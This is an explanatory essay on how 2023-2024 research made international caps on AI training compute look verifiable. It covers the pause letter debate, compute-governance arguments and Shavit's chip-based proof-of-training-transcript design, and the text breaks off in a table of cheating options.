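# How verification research of 2023 and 2024 made international limits on AI training look enforceable

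## Background: the calls of 2023 to limit AI training and the problem of checking compliance

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks whether another is keeping it. States have done this for decades with nuclear weapons. In 2023 and 2024 a few researchers asked whether states could do the same for artificial intelligence. In particular, they asked whether one government could tell that another was obeying a compute cap, a limit on the computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Their answers were guarded and mostly hopeful, and people drafting treaties soon relied on them. The question had become public in March 2023, when two widely read appeals demanded a halt to the largest training runs and some critics replied that nobody could enforce it.

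### Training runs and training compute

A large language model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released that same month, is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is the search for good values of the weights. A computer feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the directions that would reduce the error. Each round of adjustments is called a gradient update, and a training run is the full sequence of updates from random starting values to the finished model. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), the largest runs use hundreds or thousands of specialised data-centre chips working together for weeks or months, through thousands or millions of updates. These AI chips (NVIDIA's A100 and H100, Google's TPUs)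 can pass data to one another faster than the graphics cards in gaming computers can, which matters a great deal when thousands of them share one model.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. The usual rule of thumb for estimating the total from the model is six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Chinchilla, the 2022 DeepMind model that Shavit's title alludes to, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

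The compute used in a training run can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the time they ran. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a thousand of them would need about 17 days for a run of Chinchilla's size. An outsider who has never seen the model, but who knows how many chips a data centre holds and how long they have been running, can use this method to put a ceiling on the size of any run there.

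In early 2023 most people in the field expected more training compute to produce more capable models. They based this on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, and on several years in which each larger generation of models could do things the last one could not. Shavit listed total training compute first among the properties an inspector might want to measure, because it had proved an indicator of capability, but he cautioned that nobody could yet use scaling laws to predict reliably which practical abilities a model of a given size would have. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in remarks that CNAS (2023) republished that much smaller models might help someone develop a dangerous pathogen. A compute cap therefore limits a rough proxy for dangerous capabilities, as even its supporters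 knew.

### The pause letter and the TIME article

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter was dated 22 March 2023, though the public argument began a week later. By early May it had 27,565 signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. It cited OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models, and argued that this point had arrived.

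"Pause Giant AI Experiments" said little about enforcement. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Its list of measures for policymakers to develop included tracking "large pools of computational capability". It did not specify who would verify the pause or how, and its notes cite no research on verification.

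The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) appeared two days after the letter drew its first wave of coverage. It called the total computation in a training run "a good proxy" for a model's power and suggested that a pause could apply above some threshold. The institute's staff also guessed that the laboratories would welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to go on. They answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. This may well be right, but it does not address the same worry about a limit that lasts for years.

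Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked for two decades on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME on 29 March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted the large clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) shut down. He also proposed a compute cap, a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a model, before any treaty draft included one. The cap would fall over the years because better algorithms would achieve more with the same compute.

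He was much more explicit than the Future of Life Institute about means. "Track all GPUs sold", he wrote, and if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The airstrike proposal caused an uproar. In addenda posted over the next two days, Yudkowsky denied that he had proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that the allied states should destroy such a data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and should announce this well in advance so that nobody miscalculated. He conceded that striking a country that had never signed would be extraordinary, cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent, and said he did not expect governments to adopt any of it.

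Yudkowsky said a lot about punishing violations but very little about detecting them. He wanted chip sales tracked and relied on intelligence agencies to notice clusters. He did not explain how anyone would tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one inside a legal data centre.

### The objection that nobody could enforce a pause

Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, sorted the first day's criticism, much of which did not concern enforcement. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, thought the letter was hype. Others did discuss enforcement. Fortune (2023) reported that the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng saw no realistic way to implement a moratorium without governments, and thought that governments halting technologies they did not understand would set a terrible precedent. In a Reuters interview carried by ThePrint, Bill Gates said a pause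 would be complicated to enforce and wondered whether every country would agree to stop.

People debating a pause constantly brought up China. The technology investor Daniel Petre told an Australian newspaper, in a remark that Meyer quoted, that there was "no way" the Chinese or the Russians would stop if American companies did. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and others said a pause would only benefit China. Fortune (2023) replied that within two weeks of the letter Beijing had announced rules requiring an official security assessment before a company could offer generative AI to the public. The rules are a fair reply to the claim that China would never restrain its own companies, but they are poor evidence that it would keep a promise to a rival, since by Fortune's own account the motive was largely censorship.

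Drexel said that Chinese companies and the Chinese government were unlikely to agree to a pause and unlikely to follow through if they did, and that in any case it would be "very difficult to verify" whether they had complied. The first two points are guesses about Chinese policy, but the third is a technical claim that research can test.

John Villasenor, a professor of engineering, law and public policy at UCLA, made the fullest version of this objection in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, published on 11 April. He was writing about a moratorium within the United States. He argued that the government had neither the people nor the technical means to check compliance, so it would have to rely on companies and universities to certify their own, and it had no easy way even to list who should certify. Without a whistleblower, he argued, violations would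 be "nearly impossible to detect". He contrasted AI training with nuclear weapons, which require uranium and centrifuges that are scarce, hard to handle and of little other use, whereas data and computing power are easy to get and have countless innocent uses. He also asked what measure of size a rule would use and who would apply it.

Villasenor's argument is weaker on the availability of hardware. Computing power in general is easy to get, but thousands of linked data-centre chips are not, and Shavit had already noted in March that the largest training runs leave a big physical and logistical footprint. Shavit agreed with the other half of the argument. Training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a useful one, and the two differ at most in code and data, so an inspector who has found the building still does not know what is being trained there. The objection was still circulating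 in May 2024, after several replies had appeared, when *Congressional Digest* printed an excerpt from the same essay (Villasenor 2024, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

In *Stop the AI Pause*, Orrell, Thierer and Meserole pointed out that the Soviet Union had ignored the treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its programme. The example is strong, but that treaty had no inspection system, so its failure is also a warning about agreements that nobody can check. The verification researchers started from the same concern.

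### Why two states need to see each other

A small example shows why checking compliance matters so much. Suppose states A and B each choose whether to keep to a compute cap or secretly train past it. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for that state.

| | B keeps the cap | B trains past it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the cap** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A trains past it** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

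If neither can see what the other does, A does better by cheating whatever B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps the cap, and 1 instead of 0 if B does not. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 1, although both would rather have 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A government that foresees this outcome will refuse to sign.

Suppose each state has a probability *p* of spotting the other's forbidden run early, and responds by dropping the cap as well. A state that cheats gets 4 if unseen and 1 if seen, for an average of 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. A state that keeps the cap gets 3 as long as the other side keeps it too, so cheating does worse than complying once *p* is above one third. The exact fraction applies only to this table, but the calculation shows that a checker can deter cheating without catching every case. The detection has to come early, because a state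 caught after its model is finished keeps most of what it gained.

The prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic a model. If a government thinks an unrestrained race is dangerous to itself, cheating alone may be worth only 2 to it, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. It then wants to keep the cap if the other side does, but may cheat for fear that the other side will. With these numbers, it will comply only if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to comply. This is an assurance game, and it is roughly what the Future of Life Institute's staff supposed about the laboratories. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, named both games as the assumption behind his argument. He reasoned that weak checking does less to deter states from cheating, gives them more reason to cheat first in case the other does, and makes a state that cheats less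 likely to be stopped.

Enforcement is what the parties do to prevent, stop or punish a violation. In the example, verification determines *p*, the chance that cheating is detected, while enforcement determines what happens to a state that is caught. If the other state adds a penalty worth 2 points, such as sanctions, on top of dropping the cap, the necessary *p* falls from one third to one fifth. But no penalty deters cheating if *p* is zero, and even perfect detection achieves nothing if a state that is caught suffers no consequences.

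Verification and enforcement are easily confused in this literature. Baker wrote that good monitoring seems *necessary* for an agreement to be enforceable, a much weaker claim than that it is sufficient, and he set aside the other reasons why negotiations might fail. Shavit built the distinction into his definitions, calling the party that has to show compliance the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. He assumed that the Prover will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. This is reasonable within a country, where regulators can fine or prosecute a company they catch. Between states, the assumption covers a government that cheats in secret but not one that openly abandons the agreement. The latter is much closer to the case Yudkowsky had in mind when he wrote about airstrikes.

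### The research in order of appearance

Shavit named two precursors, one a paper and one a policy.

- **2018:** Hwang drew attention to the way computing power could shape the social effects of machine learning.
- **October 2022:** The US Department of Commerce barred the sale of high-performance chips to China, partly out of concern that they might go into weapons or human rights abuses. Shavit saw an opening here: if the two governments could agree on permitted uses and check them, such restrictions might be reversible.
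- **March 2023:** Shavit, then at Harvard, published a design for checking training runs through records kept by the chips themselves.
- **April 2023:** Baker published his study of nuclear verification. It bears a Stanford affiliation, but he did the work mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.
- **February 2024:** Sastry and co-authors analysed computing power as something governments can detect, count and restrict.
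- **August 2024:** Wasil and co-authors surveyed methods for detecting violations of an international AI agreement.
- **November 2024:** Scher and Thiergart published a longer survey of verification mechanisms.

The first three of these studies are less independent of one another than their dates suggest. Shavit's paper of March 2023 already cites Baker's study and the work by Sastry and co-authors as concurrent research, and Baker relied on Shavit for the claim that checking chips may be technically feasible. Their agreement that a limit on training could be verified therefore rests partly on a shared argument. Baker's link to OpenAI is also relevant, because that company would be among the first bound by a limit on training.

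## Conceptual analysis: why computing power was judged easier to govern than data or algorithms

Villasenor had contrasted scarce uranium with computing power, which he thought easy to get. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is the part of AI most like uranium. Making a model takes data, algorithms and computing power (compute), and skilled people to combine them. Data and algorithms are information, and anyone who has a copy can make another for almost nothing. Compute comes from machines that somebody has to build, house and power, so a government can look for them.

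Nineteen people wrote the paper. Five worked at OpenAI, and others worked at universities and at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. One was Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter. The group did not recommend any one policy, and warned that its members disagreed widely about which of the policies they described would be desirable.

A government gains little by controlling something developers can do without, so "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" first had to show that compute matters. The compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months and had grown 350-million-fold in 13 years. The amount of computation a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years, a factor of at most about 90 over the same period. Developers got the rest by spending more on larger clusters, which is why a record-breaking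 training run now needs an industrial building.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues called compute detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and added that its supply chain is concentrated. A supercomputer with 20,000 H100 chips, which Amazon had recently announced, illustrates why compute is detectable. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole machine draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A building that houses such a machine needs permits and a large power connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

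They admitted that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. They added that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware, so a satellite image of one does not prove that anybody is training AI there.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is also rivalrous, meaning that while one customer is using a chip's full capacity, another cannot use it. Algorithms are neither excludable nor rivalrous. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

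Compute is quantifiable because it can be calculated from the number of chips, their speed and their running time, as described earlier. At the same 40% efficiency, Amazon's 20,000 chips would take about 145 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above that size.

The authors graded the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same tests:

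| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detectable** | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| **Excludable** | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Quantifiable** | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| **Concentrated supply** | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Skilled people matter a great deal. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from researchers who had about as much data and compute as their predecessors. But citation counts measure talent poorly, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government may control where people work and what they think about. Finished models come from few developers, but copied weights are very hard to trace.

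The grades are the authors' judgements. They give good reason to think that governments can regulate AI through compute, and more easily than through the alternatives. They don't show that a hostile state would be caught, since even the best option may be too weak, and they give no value for *p*, the chance in the earlier example of spotting a forbidden run in time.

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 that arms control worked for nuclear weapons because they are physical objects that an adversary can count, whereas AI advances in people's minds and in laboratories. Sastry and colleagues quoted this argument and in effect used their whole paper to reply that chips are physical objects too. This is a good reply for hardware, but controlling chips doesn't control ideas, and better ideas reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

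### The chip supply chain

Chip production begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the most advanced chips. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a government could not quickly develop its own.

Factories called fabs use these machines to make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips when the paper appeared. In 2020 it had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the smallest chip generations (labelled "10 nanometres" or below), and Samsung had the rest. Most of TSMC's customers design chips but own no fab. The most important is NVIDIA, which had over 90% of the data-centre GPU market.

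Other firms, or the fab itself, then test and package the chips. In a leading AI chip, packaging combines the processor and its high-bandwidth memory in a single unit. Governments can also count chips at this stage, and under one proposal, assembly and test companies would help track them after they leave the fab.

Most finished chips ended up in data centres whose owners rented the chips out. Outside China, three companies dominated this cloud market: Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Most AI developers trained their models on rented chips, so a few cloud providers could see how much compute most developers were using.

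These shares describe the market between 2020 and 2023, and the paper warned that the concentration might not last. Huawei had already put a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip into its phones. Some analysts thought that a manufacturer could make high-end chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, though considerably less efficiently. Export controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, and if it succeeds, outsiders will have fewer places to count its chips.

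A treaty between rivals faces a further difficulty, because ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA all operate from the United States or places friendly to it. Concentration therefore makes it fairly easy for Washington to deny chips to Beijing, but it helps Beijing much less in checking what American companies do with their chips, unless Washington and its partners agree to share their records.

### What governments could do with the handle

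Sastry and colleagues sorted the ways governments could use compute to govern AI into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building what. Governments could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers and report unusually large jobs. They could set up an international registry where manufacturers and sellers would report every transfer of an AI chip. Network traffic could also help them tell whether a cluster is training a model or answering users' questions, without reading anyone's code. A cluster that answers questions exchanges data with the internet all the time, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site.

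Allocation means deciding who gets compute and how fast. Subsidies for university researchers are a familiar example. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" also considers ways to slow the whole field, including a quota on annual AI chip production and a "compute reserve". To create the reserve, one or more governments would buy most of the leading chips at market price and release them gradually. If the reserve's managers thought progress was too fast, they might fill only half of each order from the past six months and hold back the rest for another six.

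Such a reserve would slow progress without reversing it, because everyone would keep the chips they already had. It would probably also raise prices, and the chips in storage would lose value as newer ones came out.

By enforcement the authors meant preventing violations as well as punishing them, and their ideas here went furthest beyond existing practice:

- **Networking limits:** A chip could communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so that nobody could link thousands of them into one cluster.
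- **Expiring licences:** A chip could stop working, or slow down, unless a regulator regularly renewed a digital certificate stored on it.
- **Shared control:** A large run could start only after several parties had signed it cryptographically. Some nuclear weapons have a comparable lock that requires more than one authorised person.

The paper called the first of these methods a way to enforce "compute caps", but it limits the size of a cluster, not the total compute used in training. A cluster half as large can reach the same total in twice the time. The paper described all of these hardware methods as "highly speculative" and said that nobody had shown them to be feasible or robust.

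They proposed measures that negotiators could use in a treaty, but did not draft one. These included the registry, a reserve run by several countries, and satellite images to check whether states were keeping an agreement. They hoped that openness about compute would prevent a repeat of the Cold War "missile gap", when exaggerated estimates of Soviet missiles pushed the United States to build more of its own. They conceded that openness might intensify a race in some cases.

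Their most ambitious idea for cooperation was a joint international laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics centre. Rivals could raise their contributions step by step, matching each other. The more compute a country contributed, the less likely it would be to have enough left for a secret project of the same size. The argument is appealing but assumes that outsiders know roughly how much compute the country has in total.

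The paper's appendix on open research questions concedes that monitoring what chips are doing is "likely unacceptably intrusive in the international context with current techniques". A government could use the paper's methods to count a rival's chips, but the rival would probably not accept the techniques then available for finding out what those chips were computing.

### The comparison with uranium

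Sastry and colleagues compared AI development to producing enriched uranium. Miners extract uranium ore, processors turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment plants raise the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Low enrichment gives fuel for a power station, and high enrichment gives material for a bomb. In their comparison, the first half of this sequence corresponds to making chips and the second half to training. Both processes are slow and expensive, and their products may be useful or dangerous depending on how far the process goes.

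Researchers found the comparison with nuclear material encouraging, since governments have tracked that material for decades through accounting and inspections, and few states have acquired nuclear weapons. Computing power might even be easier to govern in one respect, because some steps in chip production have only one manufacturer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinates nuclear export controls, keeps a list of dual-use goods, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

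The paper acknowledges where the comparison between chips and uranium fails. Chips emit no radiation, so border guards have no detector that can find them in a container. A chip is also more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself, because data passes through it and the chip remains. Enriched uranium has few uses, whereas a capable model has many.

The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest once a model has been trained. Somebody who steals a bomb design still has to get the material and build the bomb, but a stolen or downloaded copy of a model's weights lets its holder skip the expensive training and run the model on far fewer chips than training took. Counting chips can therefore help to stop a state from training a forbidden model, but does little once the weights have leaked.

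### The authors' own warnings

Any scheme for monitoring computation can expose personal information and trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues worried that a regulator's records would attract spies, who could get from one break-in what they would otherwise have to steal from several companies. A remote off switch might let a hacker shut down computers that people depend on. They also thought central control over compute could help a government suppress dissent, or help large companies use the state against smaller competitors.

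Their main safeguard was to leave ordinary computing unregulated. They estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 chips of any kind. They wrote that renting enough of these AI chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million. The assumptions in their footnote imply around $500 million for a run of that size. They give $100 million for a run the size of GPT-4's, which was about a fifth as large. At either price, such a rule would not affect private individuals.

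A rule this narrow misses dangerous work that uses little compute. AlphaFold 2, a scientific tool that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4. A model for designing pathogens might need no more. Researchers had also removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published, with one GPU and $200. The paper accepted that compute governance could not reliably reach cases like these.

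According to the paper, the compute needed for any given capability would probably keep falling as algorithms improved, chips would get cheaper, and developers might learn to spread a training run over many small sites. The paper argued that regulators could still watch the frontier, because the most capable models of the day would still need the largest clusters. That helps a government that wants to know who is ahead, but it helps much less if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, which more and more people will be able to reach. The appendix suggested that compute policy may determine *when* a capability spreads rather than whether it does, and that society would have to use the delay to prepare.

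### Is compute a good enough proxy for risk?

Governments care about harm, and the number of operations used to train a model is only an indirect sign of it. Hooker (2024) made this objection in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calling existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She was head of Cohere For AI, as Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* notes. Its parent company builds language models and so had an interest in how governments regulate them.

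Hooker's evidence was that small models had been catching up with large ones. The best models with at most 13 billion weights improved from an average score of about 39% to about 77% on a public leaderboard within two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion.

These comparisons are weaker than they look, because they count weights rather than training compute. By the rule of thumb given earlier, an 8-billion-weight model uses as much compute as a 176-billion-weight one if it is trained on 22 times as much text. The comparisons therefore show that size is a poor guide to ability, but not that compute is.

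Hooker's other arguments concern compute directly. Two models can take the same number of operations to train, yet one may be much safer because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. A developer can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer or choose the best of many answers. Hooker cited estimates that some of these techniques improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but a threshold on training compute would not count that gain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still cites such techniques, along with training small models on the output of large ones, as a reason why thresholds become less effective.

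Hooker also doubted that anyone could choose the right threshold. The executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. One such model soon exceeded it sixfold without appearing clearly riskier than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data. Hooker proposed thresholds that adjust automatically each year and an index that combines several measures of risk.

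Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, conceded that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with more risk, but none of these links is tight. Heim and Koessler thought compute could still serve as a first filter, because regulators can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and can then examine the few models that exceed the threshold more closely. European law similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, without presuming that every large platform is harmful.

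I find nothing in Hooker's case that defeats this use of a threshold.

A registration rule that covers some harmless models requires only a little paperwork from their developers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds on this ground, and adds that they may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well themselves. The thresholds will need adjusting, since a fixed one covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028.

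A compute cap is much stricter than a filter, because it forbids a training run instead of prompting a closer look. Heim and Koessler said that compute alone should generally not decide which safety measures a developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and rejects using compute thresholds to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is how a cap would use them. The standard reply to Hooker therefore supports reporting rules but not a cap.

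Supporters of a cap need a different argument, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supplies one. It argues that tests of a model can find only the dangers somebody thought to test for, so a limit on compute is cruder but safer, provided experts can revise it quickly. Whether this is convincing depends on how likely one considers a disaster that tests would miss, and on how much useful work one would give up to avoid it.

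## Engineering designs for checking training runs through the chips

Counting a rival's chips shows the most it could train, but a state may own a hundred thousand AI chips and still keep to a compute cap. To check, an inspector must find out whether many of those chips were used together for months on one model or separately on thousands of small jobs. Shavit's design of March 2023 was meant to let the inspector do this without seeing anyone's code or data.

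The design relies on the fact that a model's weights depend on every update since training began. If a chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, an inspector can later ask the owner to explain how those weights were produced. An owner who has trained past the cap must then admit it or invent a false training history. Most of the difficulty is in making such a history hard to invent.

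### What the chip records

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights into pieces, called shards, and put one on each chip. Every update changes every shard, so each chip always holds a current piece of the model. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs beneath the user's programs, briefly pauses the work at random moments and saves a copy of the shard, called the weight snapshot, to ordinary storage. The timing has to be random because an owner who could predict the next snapshot could swap in harmless weights just before it.

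The owner keeps the snapshot, and the inspector gets only its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the data. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash, but in practice nobody can work back from the hash to the data or find different data with the same hash. The hash therefore reveals nothing about the model, but when the inspector later asks for the shard behind a particular hash, the owner can't substitute a different one undetected. The chip either stores its hashes in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs each one, sends it to a server the Verifier trusts, and waits for a receipt before resuming computation.

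In Shavit's worked examples, each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days. More frequent snapshots would waste more computing time, because the other chips in a training run may have to stand idle while one is frozen.

An owner could try to install firmware that logs nothing. To prevent this, the chip must run only firmware that the chipmaker has signed, and the chipmaker must sign only versions that log. The chip must also reject older signed versions from before the logging began. NVIDIA used a similar lock to limit cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards, which shows that the method is practical. It is weaker evidence that the method is reliable, because in 2021 one of NVIDIA's own drivers removed the limit and the company had to restore it.

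Shavit did not expect such locks to stop a government. Hardware specialists generally accept that somebody with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. But most of these attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide from an expert who examines it afterwards. Shavit therefore added physical inspections of a random sample of chips. The inspector checks that each chip's serial number is the one requested, reads the stored hashes, and looks for signs of tampering. An owner who does not want foreigners in the data centre can send the selected servers to a neutral site, with their storage drives removed. Shavit also derived a formula for the sample size, which grows with the number of chips a Prover owns and shrinks as the forbidden run gets larger.

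### What the owner has to explain

For each snapshot, the Prover must produce a training transcript. It contains the run's settings and random seed, the training data in the order the run used it, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at regular intervals. The Verifier must then establish that the training described in the transcript produces that snapshot.

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the Verifier repeats a few short segments. It starts from one checkpoint, *W*ᵢ, applies the next *k* recorded updates, and compares the result, *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ, with the checkpoint the Prover reported, *W*ᵢ₊ₖ. The segment passes if the distance between the two is below a small tolerance ε:

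‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The tolerance is necessary because no rerun comes out exactly the same. Tiny differences in how the hardware rounds and orders its additions build up over many updates. If ε is too small, honest owners fail the test, but if it is too large, a forgery could pass. Hashes match only when the data is identical, so the Prover first hands over the exact shard, which must match the chip's hash. The Verifier then compares that shard with the rerun.

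A developer will not hand its weights and data to a foreign inspector. Shavit's answer is a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The check then goes like this:

1. The Prover gives the Verifier hashes of the transcript, and so can no longer change it.
2. The Verifier chooses which segments to test, knowing only the hashes.
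3. The Prover loads the real data and weights for those segments into the cluster.
4. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, reruns the segments, and checks whether the training run obeyed the agreed rule.
5. The cluster reports only "passed" or "failed".

Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove the result of a calculation without revealing its inputs, would in principle make the shared machine unnecessary. But Shavit judged them far too slow for long sequences of updates on models with billions of weights. The two sides therefore still need a computer that the Verifier trusts to calculate correctly and the Prover trusts not to leak. Shavit suggested that a third party could run it, or that both sides could oversee it together if they could not agree on who that should be. He also thought each type of chip might need its own cluster, and conceded that keeping them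 compatible "may prove quite challenging". The arrangement would surely be harder still for the United States and China, because each would have to trust hardware that the other might have designed.

### Proof of training transcript

The exchange works only if a false transcript fails. Shavit called the missing tool a proof of training transcript and gave it a formal definition. Such a protocol consists of rules the Prover follows while training and a test the Verifier applies afterwards. The test must nearly always accept a true transcript. Beyond that, the definition sets two requirements:

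- The test must be cheap. A protocol is *J*-efficient if the test takes at most *J* units of computing time.
- Faking must be expensive. A protocol is *F*-hard if nobody can produce, in less than *F* units of computing time, a transcript that passes the test although its data or settings differ substantially from the true ones.

For a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a Verifier would like *J* to be about 1% of that and *F* to be several times as large. Shavit said that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more easily than a 20% one.

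His formula is looser than this description. Read literally, it excludes only forgeries that pass with a probability above 1 − δ₂. If δ₂ is small, a protocol could satisfy the formula even if a forgery passed half the time. A treaty would need a standard that keeps the forger's chance of success low.

Computer scientists already had a similar technique called proof of learning. It lets a developer show that a model is its own, for example in a dispute with somebody who has copied it, by producing records that only the original trainer would have. The idea of rerunning segments comes from this work. Shavit thought his problem was harder for two reasons. First, the Prover in an arms control agreement has the true history of the run and can base a false one on it, whereas a thief forging a proof of learning has only the finished weights and perhaps the data. Second, a government might be willing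 to pay double to train a forbidden model unnoticed, whereas a thief gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training the model afresh. Other researchers had already published successful forgeries against proof of learning, so the harder problem had no proven solution.

He suggested ways to make forgery harder. The agreement could require every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed. Otherwise a Prover could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last had ended, or claim that a snapshot of trained weights showed only random starting values. The Prover could also commit to its settings and data before training begins by having the chips log a hash of them. It can't yet know what weights a snapshot will capture, so it can't choose a false history to fit them.

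This last idea does not obviously extend to online reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data as it trains. Shavit noted this in one sentence, but developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the gap is much more serious than it looked in 2023.

The Prover must commit to a transcript before it knows which tests the Verifier will run, and the Verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods. This might deter a Prover from cheating even if no single test is reliable. The argument is sensible, but the deterrent effect is hard to measure, and an agreement between rivals may require both to disclose their tests.

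### A register of every chip

These checks would not catch a training run on chips that the Verifier doesn't know about. The third part of Shavit's proposal is therefore a directory of who owns each AI chip. Monitors at the factories would count the chips, perhaps using continuous video of key machines, an idea Baker had drawn from nuclear practice. The silicon wafers would then travel under seal to the companies that cut and package them, and the last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. When a finished chip reached its buyer, the directory would record the chip's number and the buyer's name, and the owner would have to report every resale and breakage.

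The random inspections also test whether the directory is accurate, because an owner who has secretly sold a chip cannot produce it when an inspector asks for it by serial number.

Shavit thought no single government could run such a directory and proposed an international consortium to run it. The directory would also depend on other countries noticing every new factory, which he hoped they could do by tracking sales of lithography machines. This is plausible only while countries that want new factories have to buy the machines from the few existing makers.

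### One forbidden run, from start to finish

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁵ operations, and a state that owns 100,000 registered H100s uses 4,000 of them to train a model with twice the permitted operations. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, the run takes about 145 days. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so the 4,000 chips save about 58,000 in total. Only the snapshots from the second half of the run, about seven per chip, are incriminating, because the run would have been legal if it had stopped before then. An inspector who examines any one of the 4,000 chips will almost certainly find evidence, unless the state has tampered with the records.

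The state will try not to. The table shows where each of its options ought to fail.

| What the state tries | What should catch it |
|---|---|
| It removes the logging firmware | The chip refuses unsigned firmware, and an inspector finds the physical damage if somebody has forced it |
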